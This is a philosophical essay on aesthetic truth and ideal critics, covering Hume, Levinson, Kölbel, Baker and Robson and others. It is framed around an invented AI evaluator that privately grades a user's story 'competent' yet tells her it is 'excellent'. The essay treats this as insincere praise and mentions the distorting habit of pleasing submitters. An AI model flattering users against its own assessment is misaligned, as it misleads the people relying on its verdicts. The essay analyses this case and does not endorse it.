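King raises another problem for both forms. The responses in these theories are attitudes towards the work, as amusement is an attitude towards a joke. But people also value stories for insight, and an insight gained from a novel is usually about the world outside it. After reading Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, one reader may see the world more spiritually and another in more material terms.

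Someone who admires a tyrant because he will hurt people who don't is responding to what the admiration does for them, which is normally the wrong kind of reason for thinking something admirable. Readers who appreciate a novel because of the insight they gain have a similar reason, yet insight does seem to make a novel better. King concludes that response-dependence can account for at most some aesthetic values, although general goodness may be among them. The theory might therefore still apply to "excellent", which is a term of general praise, even if it fails for "insightful".

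### Whether critics make a work good or detect that it is

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The same question arises about critics. Two philosophers can agree that a story is excellent if and only if ideal critics would find it so, and still disagree about whether it is excellent because the critics would find it so, or they would find it so because it is excellent.

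Cooke (2003), in *Aesthetic Antirealism*, holds that critics' best judgments constitute truth in aesthetics. To count as one of the best, a judgment has to satisfy a large body of norms, which critics may revise, so critics can't simply declare a work good. Part of his case draws on the American philosopher Arthur Danto, who imagined a gallery of identical red canvases. One is titled *The Israelites Crossing the Red Sea*, another is *Kierkegaard's Mood*, and the last is not a work of art at all. Since the canvases look the same, the differences between them must come from interpretation. The example shows that a work's surface alone doesn't fix its qualities, but not that critics' judgments do, since the artist's title or intention might fix them instead.

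McGorrigan thinks that critics detect value. In his version of the truth condition, a work has a certain aesthetic value if and only if a critic in ideal circumstances would experience it as having that value. He compares the critic to a chick-sexer, who can tell male from female chicks soon after they hatch. If a chick is male if and only if a certain chick-sexer would judge it male, the obvious explanation is that she can detect its sex. A cat's name is different, because the owner gives the cat its name by calling it Fox and has nothing to detect. McGorrigan thinks one of these explanations must apply to critics, since otherwise the match between their judgments and a work's value would be a coincidence.

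The comparison with chick-sexing is not decisive, because anyone who doubts the chick-sexer can wait for the chick to grow up. The nearest equivalent for a new story is to wait for more readers, but their responses are the same sort of evidence as the critics'. McGorrigan takes a better comparison from the philosopher Peter Railton. An accurate clock is a reliable guide to the time even though it doesn't determine what time it is.

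The value McGorrigan's critics detect still depends on human beings. He identifies a work's value with its capacity to give people valuable experiences, including experiences of imagination and understanding. On his view, Van Gogh's paintings are beautiful partly because people tend to enjoy the kinds of features the paintings have. Human nature therefore helps determine which works are good, but critics' verdicts do not. According to *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* (Riggle, 2013), Jerrold Levinson also prefers the view that critics track value rather than create it.

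### The shy chameleon and the deadly paint

The philosophers Michael Watkins and James Shelley reject response-dependence altogether. Their argument, as McGorrigan reports it, begins with a shy chameleon that is green in the dark but turns white as soon as there is enough light to see it. Even while it is green, it would not look green to a normal observer in normal light. So being green can't be the same as being something that would look green under those conditions.

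They then construct similar cases for art. In one, an angel stops anyone from ever seeing one of Picasso's masterpieces. In another, a yellow paint used by Leonardo instantly kills anyone who is about to look at the picture. Each painting still seems to be a masterpiece, although no critic could respond to it.

One of McGorrigan's two replies is that ideal circumstances exclude angels and deadly paint. Fragile glass is still fragile when it is packed so well that a hammer can't break it, and a painting can keep its capacity to please when something prevents it from pleasing anyone. Nobody can list everything that ideal circumstances exclude, but he thinks the theory can be informative without a full list. It is informative to say that exercise helps with depression, even if it wouldn't help a depressed person to keep losing boxing matches to their old school bullies.

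His other reply is to accept that the paintings are not great. A picture painted with great skill in a colour that kills every viewer may be useless.

The first reply is the stronger one in the case of the angel, who is not part of the painting. The paint is part of Leonardo's picture, so a defender has to explain why it counts as an interference and not as a fault in the picture. If ideal circumstances excluded anything that stops a good work from pleasing, the theory would amount only to the claim that good works please when nothing stops them. McGorrigan avoids this by letting ordinary practice determine which interferences to discount, but it is not obvious that ordinary practice covers paint of this sort.

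Watkins and Shelley argue against the claim that a story's quality consists in the response critics would have. Critics can read an ordinary short story safely, so the argument doesn't affect using them to grade one.

### Realism without critics

Aesthetic realism is the view that verdicts on works are true or false, and that some are true regardless of what the speaker feels. Cooke distinguishes modest realism from robust realism. For a modest realist, the truth of a verdict doesn't depend on what the judge actually thinks or feels, but it may depend on what the judge would think or feel in other circumstances. For a robust realist, it depends on neither, so a story could be excellent even if no critic, however well qualified, would find it excellent.

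The British philosopher Nick Zangwill takes a verdict of taste to express a belief about the work and not a feeling, which suits such a view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) names him as a defender of moderate formalism. Formalists hold that a work's artistic merit depends on properties that people can see or hear in it, such as shape and colour. This would explain a painting's value by what is on the canvas, without referring to critics. Formalism is less helpful with fiction because, as King observes, nobody is sure what the formal properties of literature are.

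The same encyclopedia entry describes a theory by the American philosopher Kendall Walton in which critics can be right or wrong about the category in which a work should be seen. Walton imagines a society whose artists make "guernicas", works with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* moulded in relief like a map. People used to these would find Picasso's flat version cold or dull rather than violent and dynamic. But Picasso meant to make a painting, and painting was an established category in his society, so it is correct to see the work as a painting.

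Similarly, a reader who mistakes a parody for an earnest romance may call it badly written and be wrong because of what its author was doing. On Walton's view, a work's properties are still those that people perceive in it when they put it in the right category, so the view isn't robust realism. But it shows that a theory can explain many mistakes in criticism without mentioning an ideal critic.

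Robust realism makes aesthetic quality harder to know. If quality is independent of every response anyone would have, even the best critics might miss it, and no further test would show that they had.

### Why "excellent" can be false on all these theories

If the six critics' grades in the invented case reflect their responses, the reply "this is excellent" could be false under every theory discussed so far, but for different reasons.

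| Theory | What makes "excellent" false | What the critics' verdict is |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | Ideal critics would not take that much pleasure in the story | The fact itself |
| Fittingness | The story doesn't merit such a response | The fact itself if ideal critics define merit, otherwise evidence |
| Cooke's best judgments | The best judgments don't support the grade | The fact itself |
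| McGorrigan's detecting critic | The story lacks the capacity to give experiences of that value | Evidence |
| Robust realism | The story isn't that good, whatever anyone would feel | Evidence, which could be misleading |

The theories differ most over whether all six critics could be wrong. On the dispositional theory, they couldn't be if they really were ideal and representative of ideal critics in general. A robust realist has to allow that the story might be excellent even if all six judged that it wasn't.

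McGorrigan thinks ideal critics can differ in what they are able to experience. A good family film may excite children and amuse their parents with its satire, and no single viewer can have both experiences. He therefore says that if one ideal critic fails to find a certain value in a work, this is no evidence that the work lacks it. Only someone aware of all the experiences a work can give could judge it completely, and McGorrigan doubts that anyone could know them all. A seventh critic who found the story excellent would thus matter a great deal to him. But his claim seems too strong for an overall grade, because if six people well equipped to appreciate a story find nothing excellent in it, that is some reason to doubt that it is excellent.

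The difference between fact and evidence matters less when testing a real evaluator than it does in theory, because under all of these theories an expert panel's verdict is only evidence. The theories differ on whether it is evidence of how ideal critics would respond or of a quality that even ideal critics could miss.

### Why anyone should care what ideal critics enjoy

If the reply is false because ideal critics would think less of the story, someone who isn't an ideal critic may wonder why that matters. Levinson calls this the "real problem" with Hume's theory, and McGorrigan explains it as follows.

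1. Hume describes critics with certain qualities, who would enjoy some works and not others.
2. Any other set of qualities would also pick out a group of critics with favourites of their own. Levinson calls one such group "izeal" critics.
3. Ideal critics don't necessarily enjoy art more than other people do. There may be many works, perhaps most, that they hardly enjoy at all.
4. So an ordinary reader, who already enjoys plenty of books, has no obvious reason to prefer the favourites of ideal critics to those of izeal critics, or to her own.

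McGorrigan gives the example of people watching films on LSD. They might have a wonderful time with *The Wizard of Oz*, but they might enjoy *Plan 9 from Outer Space*, reputedly the worst film ever made, just as much. If enjoyment is all that matters, it isn't clear why Hume's critics should set the standard rather than people on LSD.

Levinson's answer starts from masterworks, which have passed Hume's test of time and appealed to many kinds of people within each culture. McGorrigan's example is *King Lear*, which audiences have watched for four hundred years and which Akira Kurosawa turned into the Japanese film *Ran*. Levinson thinks the best explanation of this appeal is that masterworks are unusually able to satisfy human beings. He defines ideal critics as people who have whatever it takes to appreciate these works. Hume's five qualities count because they have helped people appreciate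 masterworks, and Levinson would add emotional responsiveness and a capacity for reflection. Other virtues, such as knowing calculus or being kind to people in need, don't count because there is no sign that they help.

Critics who can appreciate masterworks should also be able to recognise similar capacities in works that time has not yet tested. They can therefore lead an ordinary reader to the most rewarding experiences art has to offer, which gives her a reason to listen to them rather than to izeal critics, who can't promise that.

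The answer depends on the test of time, so it is open to the same doubt about whether lasting admiration comes from the works or from the authority of those who recommend them. McGorrigan replies that authority can't easily explain why people chose these works to recommend, or why so many others accepted their recommendations. Even if he is right, the answer is most convincing for the greatest works. It gives a reader a good reason to try *King Lear*, but a much weaker reason to care whether critics trained on *King Lear* would call a new short story "competent" or "good", because neither grade implies that the story offers an experience of that kind.

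### The case against becoming an ideal critic

Levinson goes further than Hume and recommends that people who care about art try to become more like ideal critics. Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, objects to this advice. He imagines an ordinary art lover, Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart and Monet. Oliver meets an ideal critic, who tells him that perfecting his taste will give him access to all the aesthetic value in the world. Oliver is tempted but worries about what he would lose.

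Levinson himself saw a danger that if all ideal critics prefer the same works, people who become ideal critics will lose what is distinctive about their taste. His main reply was that critics can still have different favourites among works they consider equally good. Riggle thinks losing distinctiveness is the wrong thing to worry about. He wouldn't mind at all if every city in the world had someone with almost exactly his taste.

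Riggle thinks Oliver stands to lose his attachment to particular works. People's love for some works is tied to their values and the sort of person they want to be, and a thorough change of taste could destroy that love. Beauty can also make people less interested in seeking more of it. The American painter Charles Burchfield wrote in his journal that the nature around his home was all the beauty he wished for, and that he did not envy Italians their skies. His contentment would count as a distraction under an ideal that requires people to appreciate everything.

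Riggle considers whether ideal critics could have such attachments too. He can't conceive of a person who truly loves everything from ball gowns to death metal. A critic might instead set personal attachments aside, as a good moral judge does. Riggle finds this the most promising reply, but he suspects that we appreciate art as the particular people we are, and that a critic who set attachments aside would lose something essential. He says his objections are not conclusive and that, even if they succeed, ideal critics may still be a good standard for settling disputes about merit.

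Oliver can therefore accept that ideal critics are right about Mozart and go on listening to Radiohead. But Riggle's objection weakens Levinson's answer to the real problem. Levinson argued that ordinary readers have reason to care about ideal critics because sharing their taste is rewarding, and those rewards are less of an incentive if gaining them means giving up books a reader already loves.

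### Whether a work's value is its capacity to please

Levinson's answer also assumes that a work is valuable because of the satisfaction it can give, which Shelley disputes. As King summarises it, Shelley worries that the goodness of pleasure can't fully explain what makes a beautiful thing good, or why it gives anyone a reason to seek it out. For instance, someone who recommends a bleak novel about grief will probably talk about how truthful it is. If she enjoyed it, she would say she enjoyed it because it was good.

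Shelley proposes an alternative in *A Simple Theory of Aesthetic Value*. Philosophers have usually assumed that a theory of aesthetic value must meet two separate requirements, explaining how the value relates to perception and why it gives people reasons. Shelley treats these as a single requirement. We perceive objects as having aesthetic value, and he thinks nobody can say in what sense we perceive it without also saying what kind of reason it gives us. This needn't lead to robust realism. In *Is Beauty Subjective?*, Shelley considers it unlikely that beauty is objective in the way that a planet's existence is, and suggests a more moderate objectivity that also allows beauty to be subjective in some sense.

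If Shelley is right, the reason to listen to good critics is that they perceive what is valuable in a work, whether or not they enjoy it more than others do. Ideal critics would then be the people who perceive this value, which others can miss even while enjoying the work. However, this doesn't tell a reader how to identify those critics, and she may still need Levinson's masterworks to do so.

### Whether readers like the user will enjoy the story

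The user who submitted the story may only want to know whether readers like herself will enjoy it, and ideal critics are not obviously the people to ask. If they hardly enjoy most of what they read, their coolness towards a competent story is little evidence of how it will strike readers who enjoy most of what they read. She would do better to consult izeal critics, provided they share her readers' tastes.

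Some philosophers think the only purpose of a standard of taste is prediction. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste*, which builds on Levinson's work, argues that we want a standard so that we can predict which works will give us the most pleasure. On this view, a critic's verdict is useful to a reader to the extent that the reader resembles the critic or could come to resemble them. McGorrigan describes recommendations that work this way, such as telling a friend that a film is rewarding when watched in a certain mood and with attention to certain features.

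The two questions are more closely related if, as Matthen argues in *New Prospects for Aesthetic Hedonism*, a work's value derives from the responses of its intended audience. On his view, two works with the same intrinsic features can differ in value if their audiences have different cultural backgrounds. If the user wrote her story for readers like herself, their responses would then bear on how good it is, and six critics who couldn't read it as those readers do would be the wrong people to judge it.

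An evaluator could answer the two questions separately, for example by telling the user that the story is competent and that people who like gentle ghost stories will probably enjoy it. Her readers can confirm or refute the second statement. If they loved the story, "excellent" could still be false on every theory in the table, though it might be true on Matthen's.

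## What happens to truth when good critics disagree

Ideal critics can most easily settle how good a work is when they agree. In the invented case, two of the six critics grade the story weak, three competent and one good, so all six would reject the reply that it is excellent. If the evaluator had said "good" instead, one critic would have agreed and five would have disagreed. Whether that milder reply is true depends on whether ideal critics can really differ and, if they can, on what a person claims when giving a verdict.

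### Whether true judges can differ

The British philosopher Malcolm Budd accused Hume of "blithe optimism" for expecting true judges to respond alike. Budd saw no reason why two people with all five qualities should feel the same about the same work. In *Hume and the Joint Verdict of True Judges*, Shelley (2013) answers that Hume had grounds for his optimism. He argues that true judges never disagree, because Hume's definition of a true judge rules it out, and that they agree often enough to provide a standard if Hume is right about the test of time. In 2015 Shelley published *When True Judges Differ*, a reply to the philosopher Durà-Vilà.

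Two judges can avoid disagreeing without reaching agreement if they make no judgment on the question. Baker and Robson report in *An Absolutist Theory of Faultless Disagreement in Aesthetics* that Shelley interprets Hume's readers of Ovid and Tacitus this way. In his view, both readers judge only that Ovid and Tacitus are good. Each has a favourite, but neither thinks his favourite is the better writer, just as someone can prefer one friend's company without rating that friend more highly as a person.

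The 2016 blog post *Hume's standard of taste* (also the title of Kivy's paper) accepts most of Shelley's answer but objects that Hume never says both readers judge Ovid good. Shelley's reading is also hard to apply to grades. A critic who calls a story "competent" is judging it, not stating a preference. Hume says that blameless differences affect the degree of approval, which is what a grade measures. If true judges never disagree, at most three of the six critics can be true judges, since no more than three gave the same grade.

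If true judges agree by definition, then when critics disagree, at least one of them isn't a true judge, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The blog post imagines an extremely good film critic who considers *Citizen Kane* overblown kitsch. She has seen it several times in different circumstances, so a bad mood at one screening can't explain her view. On Shelley's view, either she or the critics who admire the film must lack something a true judge has, but the only sign of a defect is their disagreement.

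The philosopher Alan Goldman thinks even ideal critics would disagree. *Sentimentalism and the Intersubjectivity of Aesthetic Evaluations* (Dorsch, 2007) quotes passages in which he argues that differences in taste survive training and wide exposure to art. He thinks critics' shortcomings and the vagueness of words can't explain all of these differences. One critic may find a painting with gently curving lines graceful, while another finds it insipid. By "taste" Goldman means judgments of worth as well as preferences, so Shelley's distinction between judging and preferring would not remove the conflict.

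Nobody can test Goldman's claim directly, because no real critic is ideal and a defender of Hume can always blame a lasting disagreement on a hidden defect. But Hume's five qualities mostly concern what critics notice and how fairly they consider it, and they leave open how strongly a critic should respond to it. Two critics could both see that the story's prose is plain, and one could find it restrained and the other flat. It is hard to say which of the five qualities either critic lacks.

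According to *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste*, differences of this kind are part of the joint verdict and don't defeat it. A philosopher who accepts this still has to say whether a verdict shared by only some true judges is true.

### Disagreement without a mistake

Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* defines a faultless disagreement as one in which neither person has made a mistake and neither would be better off giving up their belief. Michele Palmira's *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* gives the example of Bob, who says that aubergines are tasty, and Margaret, who says that they are not. Philosophers are divided over whether such disputes really are faultless disagreements. If Bob and Margaret contradict each other, at least one of them apparently believes something untrue, which looks like a mistake.

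On the simplest dispositional theory, a work is good if ideal critics would take pleasure in it. This theory can't explain cases in which good critics disagree. Kölbel, in *Aesthetic Judge-Dependence and Expertise*, points out that a definition of this form assumes the relevant observers respond alike. If they had no responses in common, the word it defines would apply to nothing. Philosophers have therefore looked for other accounts of what people claim when they give a verdict.

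In *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, Baker (2014) sorts several of these accounts by whether two people who say "This story is good" make the same claim, and by whether a verdict can be true for one person and false for another.

### Contextualism

Contextualists hold that the two people make different claims, because each is tacitly referring to a standard. In its simplest form, the theory gives this truth condition:

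*When a speaker says "This story is good", the statement is true if and only if the story is good by that speaker's own standards.*

The critic who graded the story good can then say so truly, and a colleague can truly deny it. Neither has made a mistake.

The usual objection to contextualism is that it implies the two critics no longer disagree. If one person says "I'm hungry" and another says "I'm not", they haven't contradicted each other, and on this theory the critics haven't either. Contextualists have tried to explain the disagreement in other ways. *Illocutionary Disagreement in the Aesthetic Realm* (Zeman 2022) examines Karczewska's suggestion that it lies in the tension between proposing that others take on a commitment and refusing to do so. On this account, the critic who says "good" invites colleagues to treat the story as good, and they decline. This explains why the critics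 argue, but it still implies that both are speaking truly.

Contextualists can still fault the evaluator. If its private grade reflects its standards, the story is only competent by those standards, so "excellent" is false. But some contextualists deny that the relevant standards have to be an individual's own. If the user asked whether the story is ready for a particular magazine, the relevant standards might be those of its editors, and the evaluator's private grade would no longer determine whether the reply was true.

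### Relativism and judge-dependence

Relativists agree that a verdict can be true for one person and false for another, but they think that everyone who says "This story is good" makes the same claim, whose truth depends on the standards of the person judging it. When one critic asserts the claim and another denies it, they disagree, but neither is at fault because each is right by their own standards. Relativists consider this ability to explain disagreement without fault their main advantage over contextualists, though Zouhar reports an argument by Raven that relativism also fails to preserve the disagreement.

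Kölbel (2020), in *The Judge-Dependence of Aesthetic and Moral Judgement*, works out a version of the idea. He calls a concept judge-dependent when it is correct for a person to apply it only if that person is disposed to respond in a certain way. Applied to beauty, his rule is roughly as follows:

*It is correct for a person to judge a thing beautiful if and only if, under favourable conditions, that person would respond to it with a certain kind of pleasure.*

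Favourable conditions include being awake, sober and free from distraction. So the rule is about the judge's own response, whereas a Humean rule would be about an ideal judge's.

Kölbel gives two reasons for preferring his rule. First, if a painting would please me, I have a reason to see it, but if it would please an ideal judge, I have no such reason unless I resemble that judge or want to. This is Levinson's "real problem" again. Second, when people's use of "beautiful" fits their own responses but not an ideal judge's, nobody concludes that they don't understand the word. The second reason is weaker, since people can understand a word and still misapply it, like a prospector who often mistakes pyrite for gold.

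Relativism has the most trouble with verdicts that seem wrong no matter who gives them. Baker imagines Eve, who says that the nursery rhyme *Three Blind Mice* is better than Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. If her taste really ranks them that way, then on the relativist's view she is as faultless as someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven. The rarity of her taste doesn't explain why her verdict seems worse. Baker suspects that preferring Justin Bieber to Beethoven is fairly common, and people still don't regard the verdict that Bieber is better as faultless.

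A relativist might reply that a person's standards are their refined preferences, so Eve's own standards may favour Beethoven even though she currently prefers the nursery rhyme. Baker thinks this reply leads to a dilemma. If refinement only means spending more time with both pieces, Eve may still prefer the nursery rhyme. If it means that her taste improves, and not just by her own standards, the relativist has accepted an objective standard.

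Kölbel answers such cases by criticising the judge's taste. Anyone who calls Ogilby the equal of Milton either has misreported their own taste or has a taste that nobody should have. Either fault explains why the verdict seems mistaken whoever gives it. But Kölbel accepts that a judge with the condemned taste would be applying the concept correctly, as Fungus the Bogeyman does in his example when he judges rotten eggs delicious because they delight him. Kölbel also leaves open whether criticism of a taste is itself judge-dependent. On his account, a critic can therefore say that Ogilby's admirer has bad taste, but not that the admirer's verdict is false.

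An AI evaluator may not feel pleasure at all, which raises a further difficulty for Kölbel's rule. If it doesn't, and if "excellent" works as "beautiful" does, it could never correctly call anything excellent. Kölbel discusses a similar problem about a blind person who calls a painting beautiful. He considers the option that the blind person is reflecting on how others correctly apply the concept rather than applying it. If the evaluator is doing something similar, the truth of its reply depends on whose responses it is describing. On a looser relativism that requires only that the evaluator have standards, its private grade would show what those standards are, and "excellent" would be false by them.

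### Realism without blame

Some philosophers keep a single truth for everyone and change what "faultless" means. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that the faultlessness in disputes about taste is compatible with realism. For him, the truth condition of "This story is good" is the ordinary one:

*The statement is true if and only if the story is good, whoever says it.*

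As Baker and Robson explain the view, two critics are faultless when both have formed their beliefs responsibly, by reading the story carefully and weighing the evidence properly. At most one of them is right, but neither deserves criticism. Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, defends a similar view that the British philosopher Crispin Wright once held. On that view, people can have all the relevant information and the same standards and still disagree without either being at fault, even though only one of them is right.

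Baker objects that this kind of faultlessness is too common to explain what is special about taste. Suppose Dave believes that a pint of milk costs 50p at a shop because it did yesterday, and Eve correctly believes that it now costs 60p. Both have good reasons for their beliefs, so their disagreement is faultless in Schafer's sense, but the price of milk is not a matter of taste. Schafer could accept this and say that disputes about taste differ only in being harder to settle. That would explain away the impression that both sides of a dispute about taste could be right, whereas Baker wants a theory that accounts for it.

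A realist who thinks ideal critics can disagree also has to say what everyone else should believe when they do. Dorsch argues that two opposed verdicts can't both be right, and that if they are equally well justified, nobody can tell which is wrong. The sensible response is then to endorse neither. He thinks the mere possibility of a faultless opponent is enough to require this, though few critics could go on giving grades if they followed that advice.

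Budd, whom Dorsch quotes, goes further and says that both opposed verdicts are false when the difference between them is faultless. This could be right about "competent" and "good", because a story can fail to be either. The claim is harder to accept for "good" and "not good", since in ordinary logic one of them must be true.

### Humean Absolutism

Baker's own proposal, which he later developed with Robson, allows that neither "good" nor "not good" is true. They call it Humean Absolutism because it draws on Hume's essay and because a verdict's truth doesn't vary from speaker to speaker. They don't claim that Hume held it. It has three main rules:

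1. A verdict is true if and only if ideal critics converge on it.
2. A verdict is false if and only if ideal critics converge on its denial.
3. It is a mistake to believe a verdict that no ideal critic would endorse.

Convergence doesn't require every ideal critic to have an opinion. It requires only that any who reached a verdict would reach the same one.

Under the first two rules, "the story is good" is neither true nor false if some ideal critics call the story good and others deny it. The third rule explains why the critics on both sides are faultless. Because ideal critics disagree, a person can hold either view and still be like one, and Baker thinks the goal of discussing art is to become like an ideal critic. The rule also limits faultlessness correctly. Eve is mistaken to rank *Three Blind Mice* above Beethoven's Fifth, because no ideal critic would do so.

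Baker rejects two simpler rules. One would make a verdict true if any ideal critic endorsed it. The story would then be both good and not good, and ideal critics would apparently be at fault for not believing the contradiction. The other would make a verdict false unless all ideal critics agreed on it. Then even if five of the six critics had called the story good, the sixth's dissent would have made them wrong.

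Under the rules Baker adopts, some claims about the story are true even though no single grade is. All six critics would accept the statement "the story is weak, competent or good", so it is true. But they disagree about each of those grades, so none of the three is true or false on its own. An evaluator that made only true statements could tell the user that the story falls short of excellent, but not which lower grade it deserves.

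The main objection to the theory concerns belief, which ordinarily means taking something to be true. If the critic who called the story good learns that other ideal critics disagree, she learns that her verdict isn't true, and it seems odd for her to keep believing it. Baker compares verdicts with predictions, which people reasonably believe on good evidence even though some philosophers think statements about the future are not yet true or false. The comparison is imperfect because a prediction will eventually turn out true or false, but a verdict on which ideal critics permanently differ never will.

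Baker and Robson also draw on the philosopher J.R.G. Williams, who argues that a claim's indeterminacy doesn't by itself settle what anyone should believe about it. He points out that philosophers broadly agree about the right attitude to a claim with a known probability but have given very different accounts of the right attitude to an indeterminate one. If Williams is right, each subject can have its own rule for indeterminate claims, and the third rule could be the one for art. Baker and Robson defend this only as a plausible answer, to show that relativism isn't the only way to make sense of faultless disagreement.

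Baker and Robson admit that once two people know that each of them agrees with some ideal critic, it may be irrational for them to argue. The two still disagree, because their beliefs couldn't both be true, but the reasonable attitude is tolerance. Baker and Robson say that relativists face the same difficulty. The result seems acceptable for the critics in the story. They might usefully explain their different grades to one another, but the critic who wrote "good" has no duty to give in.

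### Expressivism

Expressivists reject the question that divides the other accounts. On their view, someone who says "This story is good" is voicing approval, not describing the story. In the simplest version of the theory, verdicts have no truth conditions. Gracyk reads Hume as holding a view close to this, on which verdicts of taste are neither true nor false.

Expressivists then have to explain why people treat verdicts so much like statements of fact. As Dorsch notes, people treat differing verdicts as conflicting, ask for reasons and sometimes change their minds. Some expressivists, including Simon Blackburn, have tried to show that verdicts can be true in a modest sense that doesn't require facts about value. Other philosophers doubt that expressivists can call verdicts true without accepting such facts.

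Dorsch also describes a difficulty for any theory that bases verdicts on feelings. Several critics may agree that Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* is a masterpiece even though it excites one, awes another and makes a third uneasy. If a verdict simply expressed the critic's feeling, their verdicts should differ. An expressivist can answer that the verdict expresses a settled approval, which people with different feelings can share. But this approval looks more like a judgment than like the feelings Hume had in mind.

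An expressivist can't call the evaluator's reply false in the ordinary sense, but can still criticize it. Dorsch mentions theories that assess a verdict by whether the emotion is adequate to its object, without treating that adequacy as truth. On such a theory, the reply expresses more admiration than the story deserves, and the six critics are evidence of this because none of them admired it that much after careful reading. The expressivist can also object that the evaluator's own assessment didn't support the admiration it expressed.

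### The six grades under the five accounts

The table applies the accounts to both replies, on the assumption that the six critics are ideal, that they represent ideal critics in general, and that the evaluator's private grade of "competent" reflects its standards.

| Account | "Excellent" (no critic agrees) | "Good" (one critic agrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | False if the evaluator or any of the six says it | True if the critic who gave that grade says it, false if the evaluator or another critic does |
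| Relativism | False by the standards of the evaluator and all six critics | True by one critic's standards, false by those of the evaluator and the other five |
| Schafer's realism | Either true or false, and very probably false | Either true or false, and probably false, though the critic who believes it may be blameless |
| Humean Absolutism | False | Neither true nor false |
| Expressivism | Neither, but it voices admiration that no critic shares | Neither, but it voices approval that one critic shares |

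Calling the word "excellent" false is a stronger claim on some theories than on others. A Humean Absolutist means that it is false for everybody. A contextualist or relativist has to allow that the user, or a reader who loves this sort of story, might truly call the story excellent. Only an expressivist refuses to call the reply false at all, though an expressivist who accepts a modest kind of truth could call it false just because they don't admire the story that much.

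The accounts differ much more over "good". The contextualist and the relativist call the evaluator's reply false only because the evaluator privately rated the story lower, which is also what makes the reply insincere. If the evaluator had sincerely rated the story good, the contextualist and the relativist would have to call its reply true by its own standards, even though five critics in six would reject it. For a Humean Absolutist, the evaluator's private rating does not affect the truth of either reply.

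### Gross misjudgments and close calls

This pattern fits Hume's contrast between close calls and cases like Ogilby and Milton. Sverdlik reads Hume's essay as saying that qualified critics can rationally settle most disputes about art, and that neither side is at fault in the rest. An evaluator's praise is therefore easier to prove false when it overrates a story by a wide margin than when it overrates it by a single grade.

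The margin needed depends on the critics. Under Humean Absolutism, one ideal critic who thought the story excellent would keep "excellent" from being false. The rules also cover any ideal critic who might read the story, not just the six who did. Suppose each ideal critic independently has a one-in-twenty chance of finding it excellent. The chance that none of them would is about 74% with six critics, but only about 0.6% with a hundred. With enough possible critics, almost any verdict that a good critic could reach would be neither true nor false.

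A Humean Absolutist could relax the rule so that a verdict is false when, say, nineteen ideal critics in twenty reject it. But then the twentieth critic would believe something false despite being ideal, the sort of result that led Baker to reject the stricter rule for falsehood. The threshold would also be arbitrary. If 94% of ideal critics rejected the verdict that a story is excellent, the verdict would have no truth-value, but if 96% rejected it, it would be false.

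Neither problem affects the most extreme cases. If no one with the five qualities could rank Ogilby with Milton, adding more critics makes no difference, and Humean Absolutists can call it false that the two are equal without choosing a threshold. But a case can seem extreme only because of the taste of the time, as the gap between Bunyan and Addison did to Hume. If six critics of one period agree that a story isn't excellent, that is good evidence that it isn't, but their agreement may reflect the fashion of their period as well as a shared standard.

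## What the standard implies for insincere praise by an AI

Philosophers developed these accounts of truth for human critics, who feel something when they read a story. An AI evaluator may feel nothing, in which case it can only predict what ideal critics would say, as a meteorologist can predict a cold night without feeling cold. If Hume's standard applies only to those who feel something, nobody can use the six critics' grades to fault the evaluator's praise.

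### Judge or forecaster

An AI could plausibly have many of the qualities Hume requires of a true judge. A language model has processed far more stories than any critic could read, which gives it material for comparison. Observers can test its good sense by checking its reasoning. They can partly test its delicacy too, for example by seeing whether it points out that an ending depends on a coincidence. It has no friends among authors, although a habit of pleasing whoever submits a story would distort its verdicts as friendship does. But for Hume, these qualities serve to improve a feeling. A system that passed every test but felt neither pleasure nor displeasure at the story would have no feeling to improve, so it couldn't be a true judge.

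Many philosophers have thought that nobody can judge art without experiencing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), Kant seems to have been the first to rule out other people's word as a basis for such judgments. He wrote that if a man doesn't find a poem beautiful, a hundred voices praising it won't make him agree in his innermost self. The British philosopher Richard Wollheim later proposed an "acquaintance principle", which says that judgments of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience and can hardly be passed from one person to another. The entry uses "pessimists" for philosophers who refuse to take verdicts on trust and "optimists" for their opponents. Pessimists typically also distrust inductive inference about art, which a forecaster relies on. For example, a forecaster might infer that critics would probably grade a story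 competent because they have usually graded similar stories that way.

Collins, in *A Norm of Aesthetic Assertion and Its Semantic (In)Significance*, turns the objection into a rule about speaking. A person may call something beautiful only if they take pleasure in experiencing it and the pleasure doesn't come from anything peculiar to them. Collins imagines Smith, who has never seen Ozu's film *Tokyo Story* but calls it beautiful because it does well in critics' polls. Smith breaks the rule, and he would also break it if he had seen the film and loved it only because it reminded him of his elderly parents. A forecaster is in much the same position as Smith when he relies on the polls.

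Yet Collins also says that Smith's statement is true, because *Tokyo Story* is filmmaking of the highest order. His rule governs who may give a verdict, and he denies that the speaker's experience makes the verdict true. That is enough to hold a forecaster to the standard, because an evaluator's reply that a competent story is excellent can be false even if the evaluator had no right to give a verdict.

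The evaluator is also better placed than Smith because it has the whole text. Some pessimists follow the philosopher Robert Hopkins in requiring that a person grasp the grounds for a verdict. An evaluator that explains why the ending falls flat may meet this requirement, unless grasping the grounds means feeling the flatness. A grade on a four-point scale also suggests less about the speaker's pleasure than "beautiful" does, just as a teacher who marks an essay "competent" isn't reporting mild pleasure in reading it.

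The dispute depends partly on what an aesthetic judgment is. A system that has beliefs but appreciates nothing could have aesthetic judgments if they are beliefs, but not if they are states of appreciation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry does not treat this as a merely verbal dispute, because both sides think they are describing the state that ordinary talk about art expresses. But even if aesthetic judgments are states of appreciation, the evaluator has still told the user that the story is excellent, and she can compare that statement with what critics think.

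### An artificial ideal observer

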